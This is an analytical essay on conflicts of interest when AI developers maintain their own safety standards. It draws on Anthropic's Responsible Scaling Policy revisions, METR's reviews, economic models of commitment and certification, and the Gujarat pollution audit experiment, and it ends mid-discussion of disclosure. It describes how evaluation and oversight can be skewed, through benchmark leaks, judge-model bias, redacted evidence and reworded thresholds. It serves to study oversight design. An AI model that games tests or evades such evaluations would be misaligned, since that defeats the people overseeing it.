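# Conflicts of Interest in the Stewardship of AI Safety Standards, and What Would Make Third-Party Custody Credible

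## What a standard's steward controls, and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI safety standard is a written rule, threshold, test or procedure used to judge the safety of an AI system or its developer. Companies, nonprofits, industry consortia and official standards bodies all act as stewards of such standards. Some stewards also sell the systems being judged, or depend on money from firms that do, which gives them a reason to distort the standard. One proposed remedy is third-party custody, in which a body independent of the developers holds the standard and its associated assets.

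For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reworded a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with effect from 8 July 2026. The threshold marks the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that stronger precautions become necessary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold.

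Under the policy, the pace of AI progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If a normal year yields a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms together, a doubled year has to yield about an 81-fold gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold, from figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have blocked a release, but it would have committed Anthropic to ambitious security research, fuller logging of its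 AI development, systematic alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports.

The case is useful, though not scandalous, because one company set the threshold, reworded it, measured how close it was to reaching it, and announced the result.

### Writing, assessing and certifying

The steward of a standard is the person or body that holds it and decides how it is worded, interpreted and used. A sole maintainer is a steward that can change the standard without anyone else's consent. Anthropic is the sole maintainer of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the company's board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate trust with a part in the company's governance. The board does not need the Trust's consent.

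Writing a standard, assessing a system against it and certifying the system are separate jobs. An assessor runs the tests, gathers the evidence and reports how the system or developer compares with the standard. A certifier with recognised authority declares that the system has passed, and customers, insurers or governments act on that declaration. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes standards for AI systems, which set out what the systems must do, from audit standards, which set out how auditors must work. Discussions of AI auditing often miss this distinction. Regulatory oversight is also separate, since it determines legal obligations and consequences.

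These jobs overlap in practice. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, divide the work on a test into developing it, conducting it and interpreting the result, but warn that the three can be hard to separate. An evaluator may need to know in detail how the developers built a test to interpret a score. Some tests also require repeated trials to draw out a particular model's hidden abilities, so their developers need nearly as much access to the model as the people who later conduct them.

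At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The same officer also proposes amendments to the policy and makes the judgement calls on what it means. METR reviewed the assessment from outside the company, but had no say over the text and issued no certificate. An outside assessor can catch a company measuring badly against its own threshold, but it cannot stop the company from rewording the threshold afterwards. Preventing that requires someone other than the company to control the wording.

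### The powers of a steward

A steward's most obvious power is over the standard's text and its versions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some such power is unavoidable. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's underlying models and modes of use changed within a single year, so a safety standard written for the product at launch would have missed most of what it became. But a steward that can update a standard can also loosen a clause shortly before its own product would breach it, or replace a version without leaving a trace. The usual protection is change control, the procedure a revision must pass before it takes effect, such as notice, comment, voting and published reasons. Anthropic publishes a changelog and marked-up comparisons between versions, which makes it hard to change the text unnoticed. It has promised to publish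 each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object beforehand.

A small change in a threshold can reverse a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds updated since the previous report, one for AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The research threshold had changed twice by then. In April Anthropic settled that "doubling" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities and not to the productivity of its researchers. In July it settled that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Each change ruled out a reading under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner. Anthropic's reason for the July change is that the threshold should catch the onset of runaway self-improvement,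 which a steady pace does not show. That reason is respectable, but a steward that wanted more leeway would probably give the same one, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which kind of steward wrote it.

Written rules never settle every case, and economists call the right to decide what they leave open residual control. A steward can misuse this right by reading a doubtful clause generously for its own product and strictly for a rival's, or by leaving a question open until its product has shipped. Anthropic's rulings in the autumn of 2026 show how much discretion one phrase can give a steward. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. On 9 November, according to Zinner, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold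 either. The next day, it told prospective investors in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. These rulings are compatible because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The company decides when an expectation is firm enough to count.

A steward also controls the test materials, especially the hidden questions and scoring models. A developer that sees the questions early can train on them, or try several versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, where OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. Scoring models can also be used to skew results. In Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests that Anthropic launched in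 October 2025, one AI model stages scenarios for the model under test and a second, the judge, scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Whoever picks the judge and writes its instructions can make the scoring favour one family of models, and a reader of the final scores would have trouble noticing.

When a company is the steward of its own standard, the test materials include its internal records, and its control over those records extends to what an assessor may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could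 disclose that Anthropic had done so. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the missing material included forecasts for future models. Five days later, Anthropic based its ruling on expectations about future models.

A steward that controls a standard's name and mark decides who may advertise a pass. It can let a friendly firm use the mark on thin evidence, or withhold it from a competitor that has earned it. The steward keeps much of this power even if it makes the test open source. Anyone who dislikes the test's direction can then start a fork, an independent version developed from a copy, but the fork will have a different name, and buyers and regulators will go on looking for the one they know.

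Finally, the steward controls the list of qualified assessors. It can drop an assessor after a harsh report, and assessors who know this may soften their reports before it ever does so. Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, though since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve its choices. Anthropic also rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success.

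### A duty and a stake

A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that gives a decision-maker a reason to depart from the duty attached to a decision. A steward's duty is to keep the standard fit for telling safe systems from unsafe ones, and its stake is whatever it stands to gain or lose from the verdict. A steward can have a severe conflict of interest even if it has never departed from its duty.

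A definition that required proof of misconduct would be of little use, though one that doesn't may look harsh on honest stewards. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a safety reason, since faster rivals may add to the danger, but it is also a commercial one. An outsider would need the evidence the company withheld to tell which reason led to the redactions, whereas the steward's duty and stake are usually visible from the start. A stake can also give a steward reasons to rule either way. In November Anthropic ruled that it had met its own threshold, which brings it extra obligations, but it did so in a document for investors, who may like to hear that research is speeding up.

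The most familiar stake is financial. AI companies have one when they test their own products, and Thurnherr and colleagues observe that outside evaluators can have one too, because an evaluator that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable results.

An organisational conflict comes from the position a person or unit holds, and it would exist even if nobody owned shares. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves deployment decisions under it while working for the company that wants to deploy.

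Career conflicts arise from jobs people hope to get. A researcher at a small testing nonprofit may hope to work next year for a frontier developer, a company that builds models at or near the limit of current capability. That gives the researcher a reason to avoid becoming known there as a harsh evaluator. The minimum exclusions that Anthropic sets for its reviewers cover financial interests, family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, but not hopes of a job.

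Convictions can bias judgment in the same way. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Someone who believes this has a reason to interpret a threshold leniently, because they think a pause by a careful company does harm. An assessor who wants all frontier development to stop has a reason to interpret it strictly. Ideological conflicts are the hardest to handle, since a rule against settled views on AI risk would exclude most of the people who understand the subject. Disclosure and panels with mixed views seem more workable than exclusion.

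An individual with a conflict of interest can often recuse themselves and let a colleague decide. A company that is the sole maintainer of a standard for its own products cannot, because nobody else has the authority to decide.

### What custody adds to independence

An independent steward does not take its money, orders or appointments from the parties it judges. In third-party custody, such a steward holds the standard and the assets that give control of it: the master copy, the right to publish new versions, the hidden questions, the name and mark, and the register of assessors.

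Suppose a developer appoints an independent board to run its safety benchmark and promises to respect the board's decisions, but keeps the trademark, the question bank and the administrator's password. Even if the board is entirely honest, the developer can dismiss it when a decision harms the developer enough, then publish its own version under the old name. If the developer had handed over those assets, nobody would need to rely on its promise, because it would have to persuade the new holder or start again under a new name.

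Holding a standard's assets does not make a custodian independent if it depends on a developer's grants. Anthropic has handed the development of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep the tool independent of any AI lab. However, the announcement does not cover who owns the name or who funds Meridian, and both affect how much control Anthropic has given up.

The main objection to outside custody is that outsiders may be less competent to build the tests. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to build evaluations, and that their development work is cheap and skilled. Public institutes are more expensive but offer independence and access to classified information. The paper proposes choosing who develops a test according to the risk, with a larger role for publicly accountable bodies where the danger is serious and both companies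 and outside evaluators have competing incentives. The objection is weaker against custody than against outside authorship, because a custodian can ask a company's engineers to draft a test and still keep control of the final text, the hidden questions and the decision to reject it. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

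### Who holds the standards now

Company frameworks are the most common kind of standard with a single holder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, all of which provide for later updates. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the July version as current.

Other stewards are groups of organisations. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains AILuminate, a benchmark of how chat models respond to hazardous requests. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, maintains AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have their own joint committee, JTC 21, whose work supports the European Union's AI Act. In these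 formal bodies, employers, including AI companies, pay many of the experts who draft the standards, so the body's own budget is only part of the money relevant to conflicts of interest.

| Kind of standard | Example | Holder in December 2026 | Who pays the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic | Its own customers and investors |
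| Audit tool | Petri | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | No funder named in Anthropic's announcement |
| Benchmark | AILuminate | MLCommons, a consortium | Member organisations, including AI companies |
| Rules for evaluators | AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Member organisations, each with funders of its own |
| Formal international standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | ISO and IEC | National members' fees and sales of standards |
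| Formal European standard | JTC 21's standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | National members' fees and European public funds |

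## Why, in theory, a maintainer with a stake bends its standard

A developer that maintains its own safety standard has a reason to weaken it, even if everyone at the company is honest and worried about accidents. An example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose a company finds a fault in a new AI model it has just finished. Fixing the fault would delay the release and cost the company $200 million. Releasing the model unfixed risks an accident that would cost the world $20 billion. The company would bear a tenth of that, $2 billion, in damages and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

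Suppose a delay that would prevent an accident costs a company $200 million, and the accident would cost $20 billion in total, $2 billion of which would fall on the company. The delay is worthwhile when the chance of an accident is above 1% if everyone's losses count, but only when it is above 10% if the company counts only its own.

The company's safety standard forbids releasing a model with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and its tests put this model's chance at 5%. Obeying the standard would cost the company $200 million. Raising the limit to 6% and releasing the model would avoid that loss but cost the company $100 million in expected harm (5% of $2 billion). In expectation, raising the limit leaves the company $100 million better off and everyone else $900 million worse off, a net loss of $800 million.

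| Chance of an accident | Company's result from releasing now | Expected loss to everyone else | Net result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Gains $190 million | $90 million | Gains $100 million |
| 2% | Gains $160 million | $360 million | Loses $200 million |
| 5% | Gains $100 million | $900 million | Loses $800 million |
| 9% | Gains $20 million | $1.62 billion | Loses $1.6 billion |
| 12% | Loses $40 million | $2.16 billion | Loses $2.2 billion |

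The company's interests and the world's diverge only between 1% and 10%. A company might keep its standard for years because no test result has fallen in that range, and outsiders could learn little from its record about what it would do when one did.

Competition widens the range of risks at which the company prefers to release even though the world would be better off waiting. If a rival would take another $200 million of the company's sales during the delay, the delay costs the company $400 million, and it prefers to release at any risk below 20%. The world's threshold stays at 1%, because the rival gains what the company loses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies' voluntary commitments come under pressure because rivals can undercut a firm that spends money on safety.

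### What would stop the rewrite

Damage to the company's reputation would deter the rewrite if it cost the company more than $100 million. But the damage occurs only if outsiders notice the change and recognise it as self-serving. If the chance of that is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their frameworks between versions, and points out that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from adaptation when a company gives no reasons. If customers react only after an accident, and the accident has a 5% chance of happening, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, on top of the $2 billion the company would lose anyway.

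A modest penalty deters the most dangerous rewrites first, because the company gains least from them. If every rewrite cost the company $50 million in lost trust, rewriting the standard would no longer be profitable at risks above 7.5%, but it would still be profitable at risks between 1% and 7.5%.

Now suppose a second body has to consent to any change. If that body gives equal weight to everyone's losses, it refuses, and the company delays the release. The body can still agree to good changes. If the company shows that its test is faulty and that the true risk is 0.2%, releasing the model would save $200 million at an expected cost of $40 million, so the body should let the company correct the test.

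However, the company would spend up to $100 million to get consent to the bad rewrite, perhaps through grants or contracts. A body that depends on its money may give way for much less. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) makes a related argument about governments that borrow. Giving more parties a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on the interests of those who hold the vetoes.

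### Rules that their author can revise

Economists call the company's difficulty a commitment problem. Before the test, the company benefits from adopting a strict limit, because customers and regulators trust a company that has one. Once the test comes back at 5%, the company has already had that benefit and the limit is now only a burden, so it has an incentive to rewrite the limit.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this pattern in government policy in 1977, using a floodplain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for levees.

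The same reasoning applies to a safety limit. If customers expect the company to rewrite the limit whenever it becomes expensive, they give the company little credit for having it. Even a company that intends to keep the limit is therefore worse off for being free to rewrite it, and so has a selfish reason to let someone else hold the standard.

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast studied a similar problem for rulers. They argue that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when it is not open to revision. People invest less if they expect the ruler to change property rights for his own benefit. A ruler can win their confidence by behaving well for a long time or by accepting limits on his power. A developer has the same two options, but a record of good behaviour helps less if the developer has never faced a test result that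 would cost it money.

### Why transferring assets is stronger than making promises

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the standard account of residual control. A contract can spell out specific rights over an asset, and the owner keeps all the others, which are called residual rights. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, and the contract does not mention a second print run. If the publisher later wants one, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

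Grossman and Hart point out that an owner "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively", that is, to use this power only when it would help, because residual rights cover situations that nobody could describe in advance. A company that promises never to raise its 1% limit could still switch to a test that gives lower readings, narrow its definition of an accident, or call the release a pilot. A longer promise would close some of these gaps, but the company would decide what happened in the rest. If another body owned the text, the tests and the name, that body would decide instead.

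Ownership is also separate from payment. Grossman and Hart compare two kinds of insurance agent, both paid by commission. An independent agent owns the client list, while an employed agent works from a list the insurance company owns. Similarly, a developer could pay a custodian to maintain a standard without owning the hidden questions.

Unlike the example, Grossman and Hart's model assumes that the parties can bargain at no cost once circumstances become clear, and so reach an efficient result whoever owns the asset. If they could bargain this way in the example, the people who stand to lose $900 million would gain by paying the company slightly more than $100 million to keep the 1% limit. But millions of people cannot organise such a payment, and most would not know that the company was considering a rewrite. The rewrite therefore goes ahead, and ownership of the standard matters more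 than ownership of the asset does in Grossman and Hart's model.

Transferring control also has drawbacks. In Grossman and Hart's model, giving ownership to the wrong party can weaken a manager's incentive to invest in the relationship. A developer's engineers might put less work into a set of tests if an outside body could alter it or give it to rivals. Custody also leaves the developer in control of its internal records. Grossman and Hart note that the right to audit can itself be a residual right, in which case the owner of the records would decide what an auditor sees. Anthropic had that kind of power when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

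### Choosing a friendly certifier

A company that lets a third party judge it may still be able to choose that third party. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the sponsor of a proposed technical standard chooses a certifier. A strict certifier is less likely to approve the proposal, but its approval is more persuasive.

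Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the equations. Users who adopt the standard gain

U = a + b + c.

Here *a* is the strength of the proposal that everybody can see, and *b* is its hidden quality, which neither the sponsor nor the users know. The sponsor can add concessions to users, *c*, such as cheaper patent licences. The certifier studies the proposal, learns *b*, and endorses the standard if

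U + απ ≥ 0,

where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. The larger α is, the friendlier the certifier.

Users know how friendly the certifier is to the sponsor, and they adopt the standard only if they expect to gain from a standard this certifier has endorsed. The sponsor therefore chooses the friendliest certifier whose endorsement will still persuade them to adopt it.

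A simple example with invented numbers shows how friendly the chosen certifier can be. The example leaves out concessions and assumes that *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. If *a* is −2, users need *b* to average at least 2 among the standards the certifier endorses. A certifier that rejects only values below −6 just meets that condition and endorses the standard 80% of the time. A certifier that cared only about users would reject every value below 2 and endorse the standard 40% of the time. If *a* is −8, the sponsor has to choose a certifier that rejects every value below 6, and the chance of endorsement falls to 20%.

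In the full model too, sponsors with strong proposals choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions than sponsors with weak proposals, who need stricter certifiers. Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice when the standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is attractive.

A developer that judges itself is like a certifier that cares only about the sponsor's profit. Users who understood this would learn nothing from its approval. That might not matter to a developer whose products already look safe, but one that faces serious doubts has a commercial reason to accept a strict outside judge.

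That reasoning depends on a bad standard harming the same people who use it. Many victims of an AI accident would not be customers of the company. Customers who expect to bear little of the harm would accept a certifier friendlier to the company than the victims would want, so the case against regulation does not carry over easily to AI safety.

The model also assumes that sponsors can choose from a wide range of certifiers. When Chiao and colleagues drop that assumption, friendly certifiers can demand larger concessions, and strict ones may ask for less to attract strong proposals. A certifier's reputation for strictness would then be a poorer guide to how much it demands, which matters for AI if only a few organisations can test the most advanced models.

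### Raters that take fees from the firms they rate

Credit rating agencies estimate the risk that a bond or similar investment will default, and the issuer usually pays them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; final version 2012) models how this affects the ratings.

In the simplest version, one agency rates an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency receives an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its future ratings.

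A rating agency with evidence that an investment is bad inflates the rating if its fee is larger than the damage a default would do to its reputation, multiplied by the chance of a default. If that chance is 5%, a $1 million fee is enough to tempt any agency whose reputation would suffer less than $20 million in damage. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting or defaults seem unlikely, both of which are typical of a boom, or when the issuer brings them a lot of business.

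Competition between agencies may not help. An issuer that can approach two agencies may publish only the more favourable rating, which misleads investors who take it at face value. In the model, inflated ratings are worse than no ratings, and two honest agencies produce less total benefit than one honest agency but more than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

Bolton and colleagues then consider two reforms. If issuers pay before they see the rating, the agency no longer earns more by inflating it. If the agency also has to publish every rating that an issuer commissions, the issuer can no longer hide the bad ones. Together these rules remove both distortions, but an agency that is paid the same whatever it reports has less reason to spend money on accurate methods. Bolton and colleagues therefore add outside oversight of those methods.

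*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of similar "rubber stamping" when AI auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. Reputation may restrain AI auditors less than it restrains the agencies in the model. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always identify a lie after a default, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. It would be more extreme for AI, since serious accidents are rarer than defaults and their causes may be harder to trace.

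### Standards that are too strict

A maintainer's stake can also make a standard too strict. In 1979 the economist Leland analysed markets in which buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A minimum standard can improve such a market, but a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. A high standard keeps out cheaper competitors, and the firms that remain can charge more.

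Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new AI standard requires tests costing each developer $50 million a year. A start-up that expected to make $40 million a year therefore stays out of the market. Its entry would have reduced an established developer's profit by $80 million a year, so after paying for its own tests, that developer is $30 million a year better off under the standard, even if the tests prevent no accidents. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that critics of government action to slow AI development have raised the worry that it would protect established firms.

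A company may want a lenient limit on accident risk, because a strict one could delay its next release. The same company may want expensive testing requirements, because they hurt smaller rivals more. A standard can therefore look demanding overall and still favour the company that wrote it, so reviewers have to work out whom each clause burdens.

### When an interested maintainer does well

There is a reasonable case for leaving some standards with developers, who have the expertise and can revise a test quickly when it stops working. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that speed should count for more when a danger is close and no adequate test exists. A company may also hesitate to give outside test developers access to an unreleased model, for fear of leaks to competitors. Letting them work on the company's own servers would reduce that problem.

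The example gives a rough way to compare expertise with independence. If an outside steward wrongly refuses to correct the faulty test, it delays a release with a true risk of 0.2% and costs the world $160 million. A self-serving rewrite when the risk is 5% costs $800 million. The company would be the better steward only if the outsider made more than five such mistakes for every self-serving rewrite it prevented. A company that almost never gets test results between 1% and 10% would have few chances to make a self-serving rewrite, so its expertise could outweigh its bias.

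Customers can also give a developer reasons to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Agencies will pay more for a safer chatbot, so the supplier can profit from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. It may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis supports developers maintaining their own standards mainly when those standards cover everyday errors whose costs fall on paying customers.

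Reputation is a weaker safeguard against larger accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry. Because competitors would bear much of the damage, each firm has a reason to cut corners.

Legal liability could make up some of the difference. In the example, the company would stop wanting to rewrite the standard at a 5% risk if it bore more than a fifth of the harm. Its preferred threshold would fall to 1% only if it bore all of the harm. Even full liability would not be enough if an accident cost more than the company could pay.

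To get around this, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a highly capable system without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. But this remedy needs an independent certifier, so it cannot justify letting the developer control both the standard and the decision on whether a system meets it.

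Fudenberg and Koh give the most hopeful account of self-restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their future profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β.

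If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with the threshold, it grows at *g*(α − β). Pacing together is therefore at least as profitable as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is the constant disaster rate equivalent to the risk from racing. For example, if racing adds ten percentage points a year to profit growth, pacing pays better only when the risk of disaster is above about 10% a year.

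Each firm also has to resist the temptation to pull ahead alone. In the model, firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival would otherwise keep racing. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

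This is encouraging for voluntary restraint, but neither firm in the model can move the safety threshold. The result supports trusting firms to obey a limit that someone else controls, at least when a disaster would ruin them too.

### What the models cannot measure

These models show in which direction a stake biases a maintainer, but not how strongly it does so in a real company. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies a game-theoretic model to actual AI model releases. It treats the cost of delay as not directly observable by outsiders, so it tries a range of assumed values.

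Simulations have the same problem. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of consumers. In the simulation, keeping test questions and scoring weights private brought benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that its structure partly defines the gap it measures.

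The worked example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the company bore a quarter of the harm instead of a tenth, releasing the model at a 5% risk would save it $200 million but cost it $250 million in expected harm, so it would have no reason to rewrite the standard.

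## Experiments on payment, assignment and disclosure

Experiments can measure effects whose size the models leave open, because a researcher can change who pays an assessor and see whether the reports change. The main experiments involved pollution auditors, accountants, and students giving advice. None involved AI evaluators or people who write AI standards, so how far each result applies to a steward depends on how the steward's job differs from that of the people studied.

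### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed how some industrial plants got their environmental auditors and left the arrangements at others unchanged.

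Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

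But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured against the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least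 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know this could happen. For airborne particles, they had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

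Readings that cluster just below a limit do not prove that the auditor cheated. Plants might clean up only as much as they have to, or a captured regulator might have set the limit at a level the plants could already meet. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations because the colleges' second measurements did not cluster there. Without those measurements, an outsider could not have told whether the auditors had misreported or the limit had been set to suit the plants.

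The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some misreporting continued. In the treated group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the estimated drop was still 19 points after correcting for the missing audits.

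Plants with more honest auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

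The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% when the plant was less than 50% over.

### Which part of the package worked

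The design cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all of them at once. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

The bonus is easier to isolate because it started a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but everyone under the new rules became eligible at once, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped. Audit firms that had recently seen a client re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, but not at plants under the new ones, where re-checks were already routine.

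The experiment shows that the improvement was not just due to better firms signing up. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules. A comparison within each firm found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the new rules applied. A stricter test, which compared each firm's readings with the colleges', found an effect in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

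Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Even if the central fund pays the auditor, the plant can offer a bribe when nobody checks the readings. Checks by the colleges are not enough either if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors can still get work through a reputation for leniency. Bolton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their ratings model, in which paying agencies in advance removed one distortion but made outside oversight of their methods necessary.

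### From chimneys to AI models

AI evaluation now resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. They also cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to model details and demanded results at very short notice. A rushed evaluator, like an underpaid pollution auditor, cannot measure everything the report is supposed to cover.

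The result on false reports should carry over fairly well to AI assessors, who have the same reason to please a client that might hire them again. That is a reason to consider assigning them centrally. Re-checks could also work when a test gives a definite score, because a second team can run the same test on the same version of the model.

The fall in pollution is a weaker guide. The plants could not change the legal limit, so one with an honest auditor had to clean up or risk punishment. A developer that alone maintains its standard can also raise the limit. Honest testing makes that option more attractive, because the developer can no longer count on a favorable result. The penalties also differ, because the Gujarat regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, while a developer that crosses its own threshold faces mainly the obligations it wrote for itself.

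Re-checks also do little to help with the text of a standard. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but Anthropic could not have settled by measurement whether "doubling" ought to refer to the rate of AI progress or to the productivity of its researchers.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure is an easier remedy than changing who pays, and AI evaluators already use it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review, and AEF-1 has its own disclosure rules. Disclosure is meant to help readers discount what they are told by someone with a stake. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that it can backfire.

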